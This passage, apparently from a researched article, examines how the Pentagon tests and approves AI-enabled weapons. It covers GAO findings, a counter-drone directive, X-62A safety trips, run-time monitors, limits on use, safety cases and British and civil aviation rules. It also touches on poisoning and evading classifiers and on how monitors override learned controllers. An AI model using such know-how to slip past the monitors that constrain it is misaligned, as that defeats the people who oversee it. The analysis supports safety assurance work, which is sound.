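Both numbers are right, but neither is a count of weapons testers. The division works to build trust in AI across the department through assessment, testing and monitoring, while the services and DOT&E remain responsible for testing weapons. Its vacancies matter because it is supposed to supply tools and advice that those testers could use. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing.

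GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The Air Force reported that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much weapons testing presumably takes place. Ten projects cannot represent the 378 the department had counted by February, and not all of the ten were weapons.

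### The case for faster approval

The Pentagon argues that troops are also in danger while they wait for a weapon. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in operations, Military Times reported. The Patriot failure at Dhahran supports part of this argument, because the corrected software arrived a day after the attack.

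*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September 2026 in which Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling requests for counter-drone weapons as operational risks. A joint task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for weapon safety reviews. Officials must also create a single process that cuts one kind of security approval from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing. The memo therefore speeds up paperwork and safety reviews more than it shortens operational tests. Sharing hazard assessments could save work without lowering standards if reviewers check whether an assessment made for one base or one version of a classifier applies to another.

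Whether it is worth waiting for a test depends on numbers that vary from case to case. Suppose drones kill one person a month at the airbase until the battery arrives, and a full test of its classifier takes ten months. Waiting costs ten lives. Suppose also that the test might reveal a fault that would otherwise cause the battery to shoot down a transport aircraft with 50 people on board:

10 ÷ 50 = 20 percent

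On these figures, waiting saves lives only if there is more than a 20 percent chance that the test will reveal such a fault. If drones kill one person every five months, the threshold falls to 4 percent. The Army could avoid part of this trade-off by fielding the battery early with its automatic mode off while testing continues. But someone has to estimate the chance of a fault, and without early tests and experienced testers, that estimate will be little more than a guess.

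Shrinking the test office (DOT&E) does not necessarily speed up approvals. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but DOT&E must still approve test plans for major programs, and fewer staff could take longer to do it. GAO also attributes the slow delivery of weapons more to unrealistic plans than to testing.

The counter-drone guidance also requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent's account of a corrected copy dated 5 November. Engineers already log the hazards of fielding a weapon, so recording the risks of delay as well could make it fairer to compare the two. But an official who must report every refusal, and apparently not every approval, has a reason to approve a classifier before testers have finished evaluating it.

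## Which replacement methods work, and how far?

An official who must approve the airbase battery's classifier before testers finish needs some protection that doesn't depend on the missing results. One candidate is a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler program that checks a learned component during use and overrides it when it reaches a limit.

### The safety trips on the X-62A

The best-known example is the X-62A, a modified F-16. Developers loaded AI pilots into the jet in December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

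The jet already had "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the AI pilots "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

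A simple altitude monitor shows why that is possible. Suppose the jet must stay above 1,000 metres and is descending at 100 metres per second. A backup controller needs one second to take over, then pulls up with a net acceleration of 20 metres per second squared:

height lost = 100 × 1 + 100² ÷ (2 × 20) = 350 metres

The monitor must therefore take over at 1,350 metres. At half the rate of descent, it could take over as low as about 1,113 metres. The calculation uses the jet's height, its rate of descent and the backup's performance, not the AI pilot's weights. Engineers can specify and verify such a monitor in the ordinary way, which makes the first assumption hold again for the limits the monitor covers.

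A monitor also reduces reliance on the fourth assumption, that engineers can isolate a change and retest it. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, while the safety trips stayed the same. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to mock dogfights in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base says the flights proved that aircraft can use this kind of AI safely. The flights are good evidence that the AI, the trips and the safety pilot are safe together, but much weaker evidence that an AI pilot is safe alone.

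An abrupt switch can disrupt a manoeuvre, so researchers have also built monitors that intervene gradually. These use a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that slows the aircraft as it nears a limit. In its simplest form:

permitted speed of approach ≤ *k* × distance left

If *k* is 0.1 per second, the jet may descend at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres above the floor, but at only 10 metres per second when it is 100 metres above. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits.

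That pilot was human, whereas *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter over a neural-network controller, but only in simulation. The guarantee in such work is mathematical and depends on how well the equations describe the aircraft. The researchers designed their filter on a simplified model, then tuned it on a more faithful simulation of the X-62A.

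### Why a monitor can check altitude but not identity

DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that in later tests the X-62A used live infrared data to make 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. Safety trips can keep a jet within its flight limits during an intercept, but they cannot detect whether it is intercepting the right aircraft.

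An altimeter can measure a munition's altitude and a satellite receiver can show whether it has crossed a boundary, but no instrument measures whether an object is a missile launcher. If a monitor could reliably recognise launchers by simple rules, the learned classifier would be unnecessary. If the monitor were itself a learned classifier, it would need the same proof as the first one.

Engineers can still write rules about measured signs of a mistake. The battery's monitor might block a launch against any track slower than 100 metres per second, inside the landing corridor or answering friendly queries. The friendly-query rule would not have saved the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003, because the jet's transponder was silent. A corridor rule might have, if planners had drawn the corridor in the right place and the aircraft had stayed inside it.

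The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. On a test range, a jet can level off and a safety pilot can fly it home. A munition without a clear target may be able to disarm itself over empty ground. But if the battery's monitor blocks a shot at a real missile, people on the base may die, so engineers cannot set it to intervene at every doubtful sign, as they can with a monitor for a jet's altitude.

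Flight testers also limit test conditions rather than rely on the monitor alone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes precautions for testing a neural-network controller in formation flight. The aircraft fly only preplanned scenarios, in clear weather and between set altitudes. The minimum altitude keeps them away from the ground whatever the network does.

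### How limits on use cap the harm

Commanders can restrict a weapon in a similar way. The Pentagon's directive already requires a weapon to keep its engagements within an area and a timeframe. These limits help with the second and third assumptions because they cap the harm a classifier can do when nobody knows its error rate there.

Suppose a commander launches four munitions to hunt for missile launchers. Each can attack one vehicle. In the worst case, the classifier mistakes every civilian vehicle for a launcher:

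wrong attacks ≤ the smaller of munitions launched and civilian vehicles exposed

Suppose there are on average 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre when the attack starts, and another 0.6 per square kilometre arrive every hour. In 10 square kilometres over two hours, the munitions could meet 2 + 12 = 14 vehicles. The table shows how tighter limits change the cap.

| Area | Time | Munitions | Civilian vehicles exposed, on average | Cap on the average number of wrong attacks |
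|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 10 km² | 10 minutes | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 km² | 10 minutes | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row holds even if the classifier is wrong every time, and even if all four munitions make the same mistake because they carry the same weights. The cap is on vehicles, however, and a bus may hold 50 people. It also depends on a correct traffic estimate. If a road closes elsewhere and drivers divert through the area, more vehicles are at risk than the commander believed.

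Tight limits also make it easier for the target to escape. If a launcher drives away at 10 metres per second and the munitions arrive ten minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 6 kilometres of where it started. A circle of that radius covers about 113 square kilometres and, at the same density, contains about 23 civilian vehicles. The method therefore works best against targets that stay put and for defensive weapons that guard a fixed place.

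Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. A commander can enforce a limit of four munitions by launching only four. An area limit depends on navigation, which an enemy can jam or deceive, so the munition needs a second way to estimate its position and an instruction to stop when the two estimates disagree. A limit on target type is weakest if the classifier enforces it, because an instruction to attack only launchers fails whenever the classifier mistakes something else for a launcher.

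### The argument behind an approval

A monitor and a set of limits may together make a weapon safe enough when neither would alone, but someone has to explain why. A safety case does this by stating a claim, such as "the battery is acceptably safe at this airbase", dividing it into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. This makes officials write down which assumptions they are relying on, but it does not repair any of them.

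The University of York developed a version for learned components, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, first set out. Engineers start with what the whole system needs from the component, then build arguments about its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the battery, part of the case might look like this:

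| Claim | Evidence | A gap that a reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the dangerous mistakes | Hazard analysis | No separate error limit for aircraft with dead transponders |
| The data represent the sky above the base | A year of recorded tracks | No recordings made under jamming |
| The trained model meets its requirements | 30,000 test flights that the developers never saw | Most of the flights involve the same few aircraft |
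| The model works in the battery as it did in the laboratory | Trials with the real radar | The battery runs a compressed copy of the model |

*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) works through a safety case for an object detector in a self-driving car and reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These uses show that teams can apply the method, but not that systems with such a safety case have fewer accidents, which would be hard to establish.

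A neat argument can also hide weak evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) draws on discussions with stakeholders about certifying autonomous machinery. It identifies the lack of objective criteria for accepting an assurance case as a problem, because different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict. Suppliers may also want to withhold the details of their part of the argument to protect trade secrets. Reviewers need to understand both safety engineering and data science, and the Pentagon's depleted test offices may struggle to find people who do.

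### Britain's rules for defence AI

Britain has built this approach into defence policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) applies to nearly all AI that the ministry develops or buys. It requires teams to analyse the safety risks specific to AI and include them in the wider safety case.

Because engineers often cannot trace requirements through a learned component, the policy instead requires them to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. They must also test the AI throughout its operational design domain (the conditions they designed it for), including at its boundaries, and show that it behaves safely when it meets inputs from outside. Showing this is hard for a classifier, since nobody can list everything outside the domain, but a team could meet part of the requirement with a monitor that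 returns the battery to manual control.

After retraining, teams have to test old behaviour as well as new. Under the policy, "AI must not be adopted" if the remaining uncertainty presents too much risk, and risk owners judge when it does.

The ministry also allows the argument that the AI poses no more risk than the technology or human decision it replaces. This can make the statistical task more manageable. If the battery's old rule mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000, about 3,000 independent flights without an error would support a claim that the classifier is no worse. But somebody must first measure the old rule's error rate, and a munition that does something no earlier weapon did has no baseline.

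Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, recommends in *MAA/RN/2025/04* (2025) that early uses of machine learning in aircraft keep the model fixed after training and surround it with conventionally built safety monitors. It warns that tests cannot cover every foreseeable condition and are no substitute for sound development. The advice covers only AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so an aircraft could satisfy the regulator on all three and still carry a seeker that confuses buses with launchers.

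Putting JSP 936 into practice has been difficult. The policy requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this requirement has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. A 2026 report by Cockburn and Farrow identifies eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the ministry's practitioner's handbook had unfinished material on law, ethics and governance.

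### Civil aviation's unfinished standards

Shared standards could reduce the differences between auditors by specifying what evidence to produce at each stage. Two European efforts are under way in civil aviation, one of them joint with an American body.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing regulations for AI in aviation. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering both AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving in that direction. That month, EASA (2026) still described its latest technical guidance as a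 "Proposed Issue".

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a guide for engineers who build machine-learned systems. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. Its main standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, opened for comment in August 2025 through EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target date.

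| Document | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Proposal |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting information and use cases for ED-324 | How to apply the standard | Drafts, due 30 June 2027 |
| Reinforcement-learning study for ED-324 | Gaps in the standard for systems that learn by trial and reward | Draft, due 30 June 2027 |

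The neural-network controller in the X-62A simulation was trained by reinforcement learning, which civil aviation regulators have left for later. Weapons programs could use much of the rest of the civil approach, such as its treatment of training data. But civil regulators can generally assume that no one is trying to deceive the classifier, so military testers would have to add tests for deception by an enemy.

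### What the Pentagon requires of testers

The Pentagon has test guidance for AI beyond its broad weapons directive. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, distinguishes instructions and manuals, which set requirements, from guidebooks, which explain how to meet them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its companion for autonomous systems are both guidebooks in this sense.

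The binding text is the 2024 manual for operational and live-fire testers, which the Department of Defense applies to every acquisition pathway. For the battery's classifier, it makes these steps compulsory:

- Testers withhold a set of test data from the developers.
- The program manager ensures that testers can get the training data and the model's technical specifications.
- The test team includes experts in AI or autonomy.
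- Live-fire testing includes attempts to poison the data and evade the classifier.
- The test strategy includes a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its environment.
- The program manager sets criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding.

Testers must also support ways to raise an alert, disengage the system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode, and "enable timely detection of data drift", a gradual change in the inputs. The manual requires programs to choose triggers but does not set an error rate or an amount of drift at which the battery must stop firing automatically. It permits exceptions for programs on the operational test office's oversight list, with that office's approval.

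Programs can make these duties easier to meet by fielding a weapon in stages. The battery might first run with its launchers off, then fire only when an operator approves, then fire automatically at slow drones but not at fast aircraft. Each stage would produce evidence for the next while a mistake could do less harm. But officials may read too much into a stage that passes without incident. Six months of approved shots at drones would show little about how the classifier labels jets, and the operator may have caught errors that would have caused launches in automatic mode.

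The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety policies to uncrewed systems, because their failures pose a different risk to human life than failures of crewed systems. Testers could then push a drone closer to failure, and learn more, than they could with a pilot aboard. The argument is less persuasive for armed tests, since a warhead is just as dangerous to people on the ground whether or not the aircraft has a pilot. CNAS also warns that technical scores may not reflect performance in operations, which is a good reason to keep measuring performance after fielding.

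### Monitoring a weapon whose inputs change

The second assumption can fail after a weapon passes its tests, even if nobody changes the weapon. Engineers can check for this by comparing the weapon's inputs with those from the trials or by counting wrong labels.

Engineers can compare inputs without knowing what each object really was. Suppose the battery's classifier labelled 2 percent of tracks as missiles during peacetime trials, and 100 tracks pass each day. Engineers would then expect two missile labels a day. If they set an alert at six, chance alone would trigger it on about 1.7 percent of days, or six times a year. An alert might also mean that the classifier has begun to make mistakes or that an enemy has begun to fire missiles, and engineers would have to look at the tracks to find out.

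Such checks are further developed for data than for a system's behaviour, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). The study concerns AI agents that plan and act over many steps. One of its examples is a system that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. The system stores its own inferences alongside observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. Its behaviour changes as its memory fills, but its version number stays the same and no rule requires a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the system as it was tested but remove the capability that made it useful. The British advice to keep models fixed therefore suits the battery's classifier much better than it suits such an agent.

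Counting wrong labels requires knowing what each labelled object really was. This is easier in air defence because an air force knows where most of its own aircraft were. Engineers can check the battery's labels against flight records every day and find mistakes that never led to a shot.

Attacks on the ground provide much less information. Suppose munitions make 100 attacks, and investigators establish what was hit in 40 of them. They find 36 correct targets and 4 mistakes, an error rate of 10 percent. The true rate for all 100 attacks could be anywhere from 4 percent, if the other 60 were all correct, to 64 percent, if they were all wrong. It probably lies well between these extremes, but investigators cannot assume that it is 10 percent, because the cases they could resolve may differ from the rest. For example, a burnt-out vehicle deep in enemy territory is harder to identify than one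 beside a friendly position.

Investigators could narrow the range by choosing some attacks at random and searching for evidence independent of the weapon, such as drone footage from before the strike or accounts from people nearby. They would still miss cases where a munition ignores a real launcher, since its record may contain nothing to prompt an investigation.

Retraining a classifier on combat records can make it worse. Suppose a munition mistakes a bus for a launcher and destroys it. If the unit logs "launcher destroyed" based only on the munition's own label, and developers add the image to the training data, the next version will learn to classify similar buses as launchers. Developers should therefore treat the target's identity as unknown until someone confirms it from another source. They will then have fewer labelled images from the war than the number of attacks suggests, and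 probably fewest from the places where the classifier most needs them.
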